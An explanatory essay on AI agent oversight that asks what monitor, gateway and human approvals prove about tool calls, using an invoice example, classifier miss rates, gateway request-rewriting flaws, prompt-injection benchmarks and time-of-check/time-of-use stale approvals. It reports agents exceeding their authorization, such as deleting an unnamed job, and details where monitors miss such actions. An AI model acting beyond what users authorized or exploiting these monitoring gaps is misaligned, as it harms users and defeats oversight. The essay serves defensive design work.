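# Whether intermediary approvals show that AI agent actions were executed as intended

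## The path from a proposed action to a lasting effect

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on other systems. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as query a database, send a message or pay a bill. A tool call usually passes through other programs, called intermediaries, on its way to the system that will carry it out. Each intermediary may check the request, alter it, pass it on or report that it has arrived. The person who wanted the work done often has only these intermediaries' messages as evidence of what happened. Network engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they asked what a message from the middle of a network could establish about events at its far end.

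*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on checking what agents leave behind in databases, gives a hypothetical example in which someone in an accounts department asks an agent to change invoice 4711 from *pending* to *paid*. Normally, an application approves the change, the database makes it and reports success, and the work that depends on the payment begins. But a trigger, which is a rule inside the database that runs when a record changes, could write a notification at the same time. The report of success would look exactly the same, even though nobody approved the notification.

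### What each component can observe

The request starts with the person, who knows what they want but may type only part of it. The agent uses that message and the rest of the conversation to produce a tool call, which specifies an operation and includes the invoice number and the new status as arguments.

The next step is the monitor, a program, model or person that judges the proposed call before it runs. Its designers decide what information it receives. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model approves or blocks many of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this model's input as the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's own prose or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the monitor, and the results because they can contain hostile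 instructions. As a result, the monitor cannot trace where a value came from. If the person had written "mark the Hartmann invoice as paid", the monitor would receive a call that names 4711 and could not tell whether the agent had looked the number up or made it up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

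The call then reaches a gateway, a server that *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the single endpoint between an agent and its tools. Without one, every agent in a company has to keep track of its own server addresses and credentials. The preprint compares seven widely used gateways and finds that the choice of gateway made a substantial difference to how often agents completed their tasks. All seven work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In the July 2026 version of the standard, the tool's name travels in a header, so a gateway can route and authorize the call without parsing the body, which contains the arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that read only the headers would have a record that someone called the tool for updating invoices, but not which invoice or status the call specified.

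Behind the gateway, a tool server turns the call into a command that the database accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that the full conversation stays with the host, the application in which the agent runs, while each server receives only the context it needs. This helps privacy but leaves the server unable to check whether *paid* was what the person wanted. The server also holds the database credentials. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database therefore authorizes a command by the server's identity, without information about the agent behind it or the purpose of the call. Of the 6,137 MCP servers analysed in this preprint, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorization checks or let an earlier authorization cover later calls, so a command from a trusted server may have started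 with an untrusted caller.

The path ends at the backend, the system that carries out the action. Here that is the database, which holds the invoice record, the notifications table and the trigger that links them. The database therefore has the best evidence of what happened, but it contains almost no evidence of what anyone wanted to happen.

Real deployments often combine several of these roles in one program, and a check's position determines what information it gets. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a preprint on certifying the reliability of agent systems, compares three positions. A hook inside the agent's own framework gets the parsed call and the agent's identity. A component on the tool protocol gets every call and result in structured form, whichever framework the agent uses, but does not get reasoning that never leads to a call. A proxy on the connection to the model's provider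 gets raw requests and responses, has to reconstruct their meaning, and cannot by itself identify which of several agents in one process acted. In any position, a component receives a tool's result only after the tool has run.

### Four separate questions

The person in accounts is the *sender*, the party that issued an action, or had an agent issue it, and wants to know what happened. An *approval* is a decision, before execution, that a described action may go ahead. An *acknowledgement* is a message that a component has received, stored or forwarded a request. An *effect* is a lasting change that an action leaves in a system, whether or not anyone requested it, so the stray notification and the new invoice status are both effects. *End-to-end confirmation* is evidence from the place where the effect occurs that the effect matches what the sender asked for. An approval comes too early to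 contain this evidence, and an acknowledgement, though later, often comes from a component that could not observe the effect.

When the sender asks "did it work?", four questions hide in that one, and the invoice can fail any of them while passing others.

| Question | How invoice 4711 could fail it | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action permitted? | The person has no authority to mark invoices as paid | In the access rules and policies that apply at that moment |
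| Was it the one intended? | The person meant invoice 4171 | With the person, and partly in what they wrote |
| Did it run? | The tool server crashed before it sent the command | In the backend |
| Did it leave only the intended effect? | The trigger also wrote a notification | In the backend, in every place the action could have changed |

Software can check whether an action would follow the rules before it happens, and check again afterwards, for example by confirming that a payment stayed under its limit. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, a workshop paper on how agents pass authority to one another, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) sharply distinguish this yes-or-no question from whether the action would do what the user wanted. They argue that the answer to the second question is always an estimate, because the action has to be compared with what is in the user's mind.

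*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of agents tend to measure only whether the model chose a plausible action or whether the final state met the benchmark's condition. Safe delegation also depends on what happens between the two, including the authority of the person asking, permission under current conditions, and observation of important side effects. An agent's fluent account of what it did doesn't verify any of these.

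### Careful file transfer

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) examined where in a network a designer should put functions such as error checking. They argued that only the application at the two ends knows enough to perform some functions completely and correctly. A version inside the network may help, but it cannot replace the one at the ends. Their example was "careful file transfer", which means moving a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. The task has five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

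1. The transfer program on A has the file system read the file from disk. A hardware fault may yield wrong data even though the file was correct when it went onto the disk.
2. The program hands the data to communication software, which splits it into packets. A bug may spoil the data during copying, or the processor or memory may have a momentary fault.
3. The network carries the packets to B. It may lose a packet, change some of its bits or deliver it twice.
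4. Communication software on B unpacks the data and passes it to the other half of the transfer program, with the same risks from copying and hardware as on A.
5. That half has the file system on B write the file to disk, which means more copying and more of the same risks.

Either computer may also crash partway, after doing some unknown share of the work.

One remedy is to reinforce every step with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries. This requires every program along the path to be correct, and the programmer who writes the transfer program does not write all of them. Saltzer and his colleagues preferred a single check at the end. The file is stored with a checksum, a short value calculated from its contents with enough redundancy that damage will almost certainly cause a mismatch. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum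 and sends it to A, which compares it with the original checksum. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match, and otherwise starts again.

The comparison is decisive because B reads the file back from disk, which puts the check after all five steps. It therefore catches damage from any of them, including kinds nobody thought to list. An earlier check would miss damage from the steps that follow it. A perfect network would remove the faults in the third step, but the program would still need its checksum for the other four. Since the checksum also catches network errors, a better network reduces retries without changing whether the sender can trust the result.

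The paper illustrates this with a case from M.I.T., where several local networks were joined by gateways (computers that passed packets from one network to the next, unlike the gateways that handle an agent's tool calls). Each hop between gateways had its own packet checksum, so application programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checksums protected packets only on the wire, not in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million as it copied data from its input buffer to its output buffer. The checksum for the next hop then covered the swapped bytes, so the check worked as designed but passed the damaged packet. At that rate, a file of 100,000 bytes had roughly a one in ten chance of damage each time it went through the gateway. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners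 ended up comparing them with old printed listings and correcting them by hand.

Saltzer and his colleagues still saw a use for checks along the way. They considered a network that loses one message in every hundred. If losses are independent, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts, so a program that checked only at the end might retry almost forever. Some effort to make the network more reliable greatly reduces these retries. Because that effort is meant to improve performance, it can stop well short of perfect reliability, particularly since the extra checking adds overhead for every application on a shared network, including those that don't need it. They also applied the argument to delivery acknowledgements and duplicate messages, among other things, and called it a guideline rather than an absolute rule.

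### How far the argument carries over to agents

Much as the packet checksum in the M.I.T. case covered only one hop, a monitor's approval covers the call only as the monitor received it and gives no protection against what happens to the call afterwards. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a preprint, applies the 1984 argument to trust between agents: an intermediate layer can screen agents and track their reputations, but only the endpoints, ultimately the application and its human owners, hold the truth about whether an answer is right.

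Identifying the endpoints requires looking at how a system is used, as Saltzer and colleagues showed with digitized speech. In a live conversation, a listener who misses a word can ask for it again, so the network should let damaged packets through rather than delay the rest. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. For an agent's action, the near end has to be the sender, or an application that speaks for the sender, and the far end is the state that the backend has stored. The agent can't be the near end even though it issued the call. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the agent both defines the approved result and reports the result that occurred, it is vouching for itself.

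A tool call differs from a file transfer in two ways. First, a file should arrive bit for bit as it left, whereas a tool call is supposed to change form on the way. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) lists translation among a gateway's ordinary jobs, and the worked example in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a check that deliberately rewrites the agent's arguments. A checksum of the original call would no longer match after such changes, so the comparison has to be between the result that the sender approved and the result that the backend holds. Second, a checksum covers the whole file, but an action may have effects outside the record being checked. Someone who looked only at the record for invoice 4711 would find it correctly marked as paid and miss the notification.

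A careful file transfer can discard a bad copy and try again with little loss, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover. Checks before execution are therefore more valuable for agents than the 1984 argument allows. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* notes that a limit on an irreversible action can be enforced only by refusing the action before it happens. A later check can at best withhold the result.

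The hardest difference is that there is no original to compare the result against. The invoice has something close to one, because the sender can write down the approved result in advance: the status of 4711 changes from *pending* to *paid*, and other business data stays the same. The sender could not do this for an instruction such as "sort out the overdue invoices". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a user cannot list in advance every permission an agent may need, because new sub-goals appear during the work and the world changes meanwhile. *Intent Contracts* (2026) proposes that an agent should quote the user in support of each step, but acknowledges that a genuine quotation proves only what the user said, and that someone must still judge whether it authorizes the step.

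One approach is to check actions against an interpretation of the user's request instead of the user's state of mind. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a program interprets the user's stated request and authorizes whatever part of that interpretation existing policies permit. A check at the end of the path can then compare the result with what was authorized, but if the program misread the request, an action that matched the misreading would pass every later check.

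Bhatia and Neuman go further and argue that nobody can definitively confirm intent, even afterwards, because what users report after seeing the outcome is a noisy proxy for what they wanted before. That seems right for open-ended work but too strong for the invoice example. A person who meant 4171 will recognise the mistake as soon as they see that 4711 was marked as paid instead. But only that person can recognise it, because no program between them and the database has the number they meant.

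## What a monitor or a person judges when approving an action

Before an action runs, an approver has only a description of it, such as the tool's name and the arguments in the call. A fixed policy checks this description against a written rule, while a language model or a person compares it with a looser impression of what the task requires.

Suppose two people in accounts both type "mark invoice 4711 as paid", but one of them meant 4171 and swapped two digits. Their agents produce identical tool calls. Even better software cannot tell the two cases apart if it has only the messages and the calls. It must either allow both actions, including the one that person did not want, or block both, including the one the other person did want.

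### Fixed policies

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company SportsVision AI, describes a gateway that applies a fixed policy to tool calls. The gateway takes in the tool's name, the arguments and the role of the user who most recently sent a validly signed message. It then checks, in order, that the policy lists the user's role for that tool, that the arguments respect limits on such things as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and that the call does not exceed a rate limit. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a short reason code.

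A policy for the invoice system might let anyone with the accounts role change an invoice from *pending* to *paid*. The call for 4711 uses a permitted tool, comes from the right role and sets a permitted value, so the gateway is correct to allow it, even though the person meant invoice 4171. A stricter rule might require that the invoice be pending and below €5,000, but 4711 could easily meet both conditions. Only a rule that mentioned 4171 would catch the mistake, and nobody could write that rule without already knowing which invoice the person meant. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway does not model the intent behind a request beyond its role and arguments.

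In the preprint, Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario against a model if it attempted the dangerous call even once. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. The main result is that with the gateway in place, the attacks' success rate was 0% for every model. But this follows almost directly from the set-up, because each scenario needed a tool that the policy reserved for owners, and Kodathala had set the caller's role to non-owner. The result is evidence that the gateway applies its rule in the same way regardless of the model, but it doesn't show how often a realistic policy would be wrong.

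A second test shows that a strict rule can block legitimate payments. It used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to hostile instructions, and a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a first payment to a new payee that the user did intend, the reverse of the invoice mistake. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 test pairs.

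A rule can also take earlier steps into account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can spot the violation only by connecting the file's history with the user's restriction.

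Their monitor records which files came from which data, and returns "unknown" when that record is incomplete. It detected 89.2% of 120 staged violations. Among the 80 that depended on earlier steps, it detected 86.2%, but this fell to 37.5% when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's stated restriction. Much of the monitor's success therefore depended on the user having said what the agent must not do. The person who typed 4711 by mistake had given no such restriction for a monitor to check.

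### Models that read the conversation

A model can judge requests that nobody wrote a rule for. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode bases its decisions on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It flags calls in a fast first pass, then reasons about the flagged ones in a slower second pass. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, so a model is now the usual approver for many users.

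One of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block closely resembles the wrong-invoice case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never named that job. For the same reason, it could block the call for 4711 when the user says "mark the Hartmann invoice as paid", even if the agent looked the number up correctly. But if the user typed 4711 by mistake, the number would appear in the user's own message, so the classifier would probably allow the call.

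Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees. The classifier's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it allows, depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent evaluation on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the action's target, extent or risk was not. The other figures in the table come from Anthropic, which sells the product, though the AI safety startup Apollo Research supplied one set of attacks.

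| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized | 17% | Anthropic |
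| Actions that exceeded the user's authorization in ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests took place months apart, on a classifier that Anthropic kept changing. The 17% is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

The last row covers only the actions that the classifier judged. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without running the classifier, and these made up more than a third of the actions in the evaluation. Counting them raises the miss rate to 81.0%. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it judged. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not claim that the two results conflict.

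In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action, which suggests why ambiguous tasks are so hard. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of the code's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Marking the wrong invoice as paid is a similar case because nothing about the command looks dangerous, so the low miss rates for data leaks offer little reassurance about it.

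### People at a prompt

When the sender of a request also approves the action, they know which action they meant, which is information that no program has. Whether they can use it to catch a mistake depends on what the prompt shows. If they meant invoice 4171, the prompt "Set invoice 4711 to paid?" is enough only if they remember the number and read the digits carefully. If they know only that the Hartmann bill is due, they need to see the supplier's name. A colleague who answers prompts on the sender's behalf may not know which invoice the sender meant.

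Hossain and colleagues measured how much the contents of a prompt matter. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the violating requests.
- With the exact arguments added, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
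- With the same facts organised around the combined consequence of those steps, they approved 24.2%.

The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. The fullest interface roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The analysis was exploratory, and violations are surely much rarer in ordinary work than in this study. Even so, people who were shown the relevant facts still approved about a quarter of the violations.

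Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93%, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figures don't show how often users approve something they should refuse. To measure such errors, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

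The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, so a classifier could judge them without knowing what anyone wanted. The study is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, but much weaker evidence about cases such as the invoice, where the person knows something the classifier does not. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

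People may approve an action that goes beyond the assigned task even after a model warns them about it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that came back to them.

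Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88.2% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome. Yan therefore separates what the task authorized from what the participant would like. A person asked to approve an action can extend the original request as well as check the action against it, so the approval rates combine lapses of attention with changes of mind.

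Asking people to approve larger units of work, such as whole plans, might make better use of their attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so this doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope before a task starts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It recommends that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended. In the accounts department, a plan that listed the suppliers to mark as paid would give the person a better chance of spotting the wrong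 one than thirty separate requests would.

Some systems use a model to decide when to ask a person for approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents, prompts a model to require approval for actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. Its examples include submitting a form, so a person would be asked to approve a change to an invoice made through a web form. But the test concerns the type of action, so the person still has to notice if a number on the invoice is wrong.

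### Why a block rate is not a success rate

A block rate is the share of forbidden calls that a checker stopped. Suppose agents make 1,000 calls to update invoices, 20 of them break a rule, and the gateway blocks all 20, for a block rate of 100%. The rate would still be 100% if half of the other 980 calls updated the wrong invoice, because it is calculated only from the forbidden calls.

In Kodathala's banking test, with the gateway in place, the attackers' success rate was 0% for both models tested. While under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 40% of its users' tasks and Fable 5 completed none. The attackers' success rate alone would not have shown this difference. Fable 5 also completed none under attack without the gateway, so the gateway did not cause its failure.

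Allowing every call doesn't ensure success either. Hossain and colleagues ran two agents on 120 legitimate tasks each with no gate, and one agent failed to complete 16 tasks and the other 10. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions and task completion separately. The system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The completion rate is closer to what a sender wants to know, but to calculate it, someone has to examine what happened after the calls ran.

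### The case for approving in advance

Unlike later checks, approvals can prevent harm. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks as a result. The protection is worth losing those tasks when the harm is a leaked file or an unrecoverable payment, though the attacks were staged and real ones may differ.

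Another advantage of fixed policies is that anyone with the rule and a record of the call can repeat the check and get the same answer. They're also fast, with decisions taking at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's model tests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve used deterministic enforcement, which Michael and Roesner consider more predictable and robust than relying on a model, but none of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

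A rule's exactness also depends on how its inputs are produced. Yan built a separate prototype in which a model sorts tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and fixed rules then apply to each category. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that did not. The rule worked as written, but the model had put these tools in the wrong category.

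Fixed policies therefore suit restrictions that a company can state without knowing what a particular user wants. For example, a gateway can reliably enforce "Only the accounts department may mark invoices as paid" if every call passes through the gateway and does not change after approval.

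## How an approved action can change before it runs

An approval covers an action as it was described at one moment, but the action runs later. A program between the monitor and the database may alter the request after the monitor approves it. The facts behind the approval may also change while the request stays the same. Suppose someone approves the change to invoice 4711 at 9:00, the company adds the supplier, Hartmann, to its blocklist at 9:20, and the call runs at 9:40. The call matches the approval exactly, but nobody would have approved it at 9:40. This is a *stale approval*, meaning that the facts behind it changed before the action ran.

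These failures need different remedies. Comparing the approved request with the submitted one would reveal an alteration but not the blocklisting, because in that case the two requests are identical.

### When a program rewrites the request

There is often a good reason for a gateway to rewrite a call. Many existing company services don't accept MCP calls, only ordinary web requests in a format documented with OpenAPI, a standard for describing such services. To connect the two, a gateway puts the tool call's arguments into different parts of a web request. The invoice number might go into the path, which identifies the record, and the new status into the query, which holds further options. Other values might go into headers, which carry information such as credentials.

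Agentgateway, an open-source gateway, had a flaw in this translation before version 0.12.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the gateway did not sanitize the values it placed in paths, queries and headers. An argument could therefore affect parts of the request beyond its own field. For example, a value meant to supply only an invoice number could have added an option the tool never offered. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq* (2026), rates the flaw as moderate and says it affected only deployments that used the OpenAPI translation.

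*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) reports that three other projects, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla, had the same kind of problem. The four projects used different programming languages and web libraries, which suggests the mistake is easy to make whenever a program builds one kind of request out of another.

The fix keeps each argument in its own field. Agentgateway now encodes characters with a special meaning in web addresses, so that the receiving service treats them as plain data. It also accepts only headers listed in the service's description and no longer lets arguments replace protected or existing headers. As Guan points out, the gateway has to do this itself because the software that later sends the request can't recover the intended boundaries between fields.

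A monitor placed before the gateway could not have caught the problem by comparing the call with the user's instructions, because the gateway had not yet built the harmful request. Checking the request after the last translation solves this, but the translated request may be harder for a person or a model to interpret. A company could have a person approve a readable description and a program check that the final request matches it.

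A gateway can also forward content that its policy never checked, even without altering the request. Before version 1.4.0, if a request was too large for agentgateway's buffer, a policy could inspect only the beginning, while the gateway forwarded the whole request. The newer version gives a policy the request body only if all of it fits in the buffer. Otherwise, the rule fails to evaluate. But a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate does not block the request, so the documentation recommends rules that specify what to allow or require.

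Guan also found that Agentgateway could apply one route's policy to a call but send the call over a connection that an earlier session had opened to a different backend. It now records which backend belongs to each session and rejects a mismatch. The July 2026 version of MCP removes these sessions, but gateways that translate calls or inspect request bodies still have to do so correctly. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a similar problem in Envoy AI Gateway, where a parsing difference could alter MCP messages.

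Sometimes the arguments change while a call waits for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares how frameworks for building agents handle this pause. The OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval to the exact arguments and refuses to resume if they differ. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, so the approval offers no protection if another program has edited that state. These results describe each framework's documented approval functions, and a developer could add a stricter check.

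### When the facts change

Computer scientists call the blocklist problem a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, assumes that it still holds, and acts after it has changed. In a classic case, a program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, but before it opens the file, someone makes that name point to a different one. Operating systems can prevent this, for example by combining the check and the use in one operation, but agents usually check and act in separate tool calls and spend time reasoning in between.

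*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for studying this problem in agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which Kodathala also used for the banking test. They removed tasks based on hostile instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a check and a later use require at least two. This left 66 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They labelled 56 as potentially vulnerable because an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged.

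They then tested three countermeasures, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent planned.
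- Fusing two tools into one removed the model's reasoning between the calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls an agent makes during a task) that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number of flawed trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which could easily be due to chance. The labels also mark where a change *could* have caused trouble, so the results don't show how often data changes at the wrong moment in practice.

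Fused tools help most when the model's reasoning causes the delay. They would do little for the Hartmann invoice, where forty minutes passed between a person's approval and the call. *Approve What, Exactly?* also found that a single model turn could leave 20 approvals pending in each of the five frameworks with a built-in pause. A person working through that queue might reach the last request long after the agent gathered the facts behind it.

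A later study, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, examined ten open-source agents that operate web browsers and found that TOCTOU flaws were widespread. Web pages change while an agent is deciding what to do. An advertisement may cover the button it meant to click, a price may rise, or a one-time code may expire. The study defines the flaw by comparing the page's state when the agent checked it, *s*<sub>c</sub>, with its state when the agent acts, *s*<sub>u</sub>. If Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*, a flaw requires both that the state changed and that

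Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

By the time an approved click runs, it can land on a different target. An approval can also become stale when the target stays the same. The call for invoice 4711 refers to the same invoice at 9:00 and at 9:40, but the supplier's standing has changed. The comparison between approval and execution therefore has to include both the action's target and the facts that made the action acceptable.

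Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the agent plans, then checking that record just before the agent acts. If something relevant has changed, the system cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but cannot eliminate it, because browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program decides what to do.

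Few studies have examined this problem in agents. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), places only these two in the TOCTOU category. Rashidi traces the problems in both to a broader fault, in which systems check authorization once and then trust it indefinitely. That fault also includes permissions that outlast the task they were meant for.

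### Binding an approval to one request

*Binding* means tying an approval to exact arguments, a state of the data, a time limit and a single use. For the Hartmann invoice, it could work as follows.

1. A program writes the request in a *canonical form*, one agreed way of writing the same content. Otherwise two programs might list the fields in a different order, and a comparison would treat identical requests as different. *ZeroGate* (2026), a preprint on approvals for agents, describes a program that sorts the field names, keeps lists in their original order and rejects values it can't represent faithfully. Its format is not an established standard across programming languages, so a verifier in another language might produce different text from the same request.
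2. The program calculates a *hash* of that text, a short value that works like the checksum in careful file transfer but also resists deliberate tampering. Changing 4711 to 4712 produces a different hash, and with a strong hash function nobody can feasibly find another request that produces the same one.
3. The approval records the versions of the data and rules behind the decision, such as version 7 of the invoice record, version 3 of Hartmann's supplier record and version 12 of the payment policy.
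4. The approval receives an expiry time, perhaps an hour after the decision.
5. A trusted component keeps track of whether anyone has used the approval. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' calls, a permit covers one exact call, and the system uses it up before the tool runs. The permit stays used even if the tool then fails, so another attempt requires a new one.
6. Just before execution, a program repeats every check against the request it is about to submit.

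If *r* is the approved request, *C* puts a request in canonical form and *H* calculates the hash, then the approval stores *H*(*C*(*r*)). At execution, the program has a request *r*′ and goes ahead only if

*H*(*C*(*r*′)) = *H*(*C*(*r*)),

the recorded versions are still current, the approval has not expired and nobody has used it.

The last step can also contain a TOCTOU flaw. If the program rechecks Hartmann's record and sends the command a second later, the company could block Hartmann during that second. A database can prevent this with a transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or all fail. The transaction could lock Hartmann's record, repeat the checks, mark the approval as used and change the invoice. Anyone trying to block Hartmann would have to wait until the transaction finished. Preventing the flaw is much harder when the approvals, the supplier list and the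 invoices are in separate systems, because no single transaction covers them all.

Someone also has to decide which facts an approval is tied to. The blocklisting changes Hartmann's supplier record but leaves the invoice record at version 7, so an approval tied only to the invoice record would pass every check at 9:40. But tying approvals to more data causes unnecessary refusals. If the approval included the version of the whole supplier record, a correction to Hartmann's phone number would invalidate it. Each refusal may lead to another prompt, and Claude Code users already accept nearly all the prompts they receive.

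Checking only whether Hartmann is on the blocklist would avoid the phone-number problem. But checking specific conditions detects only the changes that someone thought to list, whereas a version number changes whenever anyone edits the record. Checking the version number is probably worth an occasional unnecessary refusal when the payment is large, but checking a few conditions may be enough for a routine change that is easy to reverse.

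### What existing designs recheck

Some systems save the call while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. Once someone approves the call, the system resumes from this snapshot, so the parameters cannot change during the wait. For example, if an agent had matched "the Hartmann invoice" to invoice 4711 before the pause, the call would still refer to 4711 even if a second Hartmann invoice had arrived in the meantime.

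The snapshot keeps the arguments fixed, but the records and other conditions the action depends on can still change. In Pan and Hou's design, the agent can work on other tasks while it waits, so it might even change the relevant records itself. The saved risk assessment can also go out of date. For example, the system treats overwriting published content as riskier than overwriting a draft, and someone might publish the draft during the wait. The system checks role and scope before the pause, so resuming from the saved point does not by itself repeat those checks.

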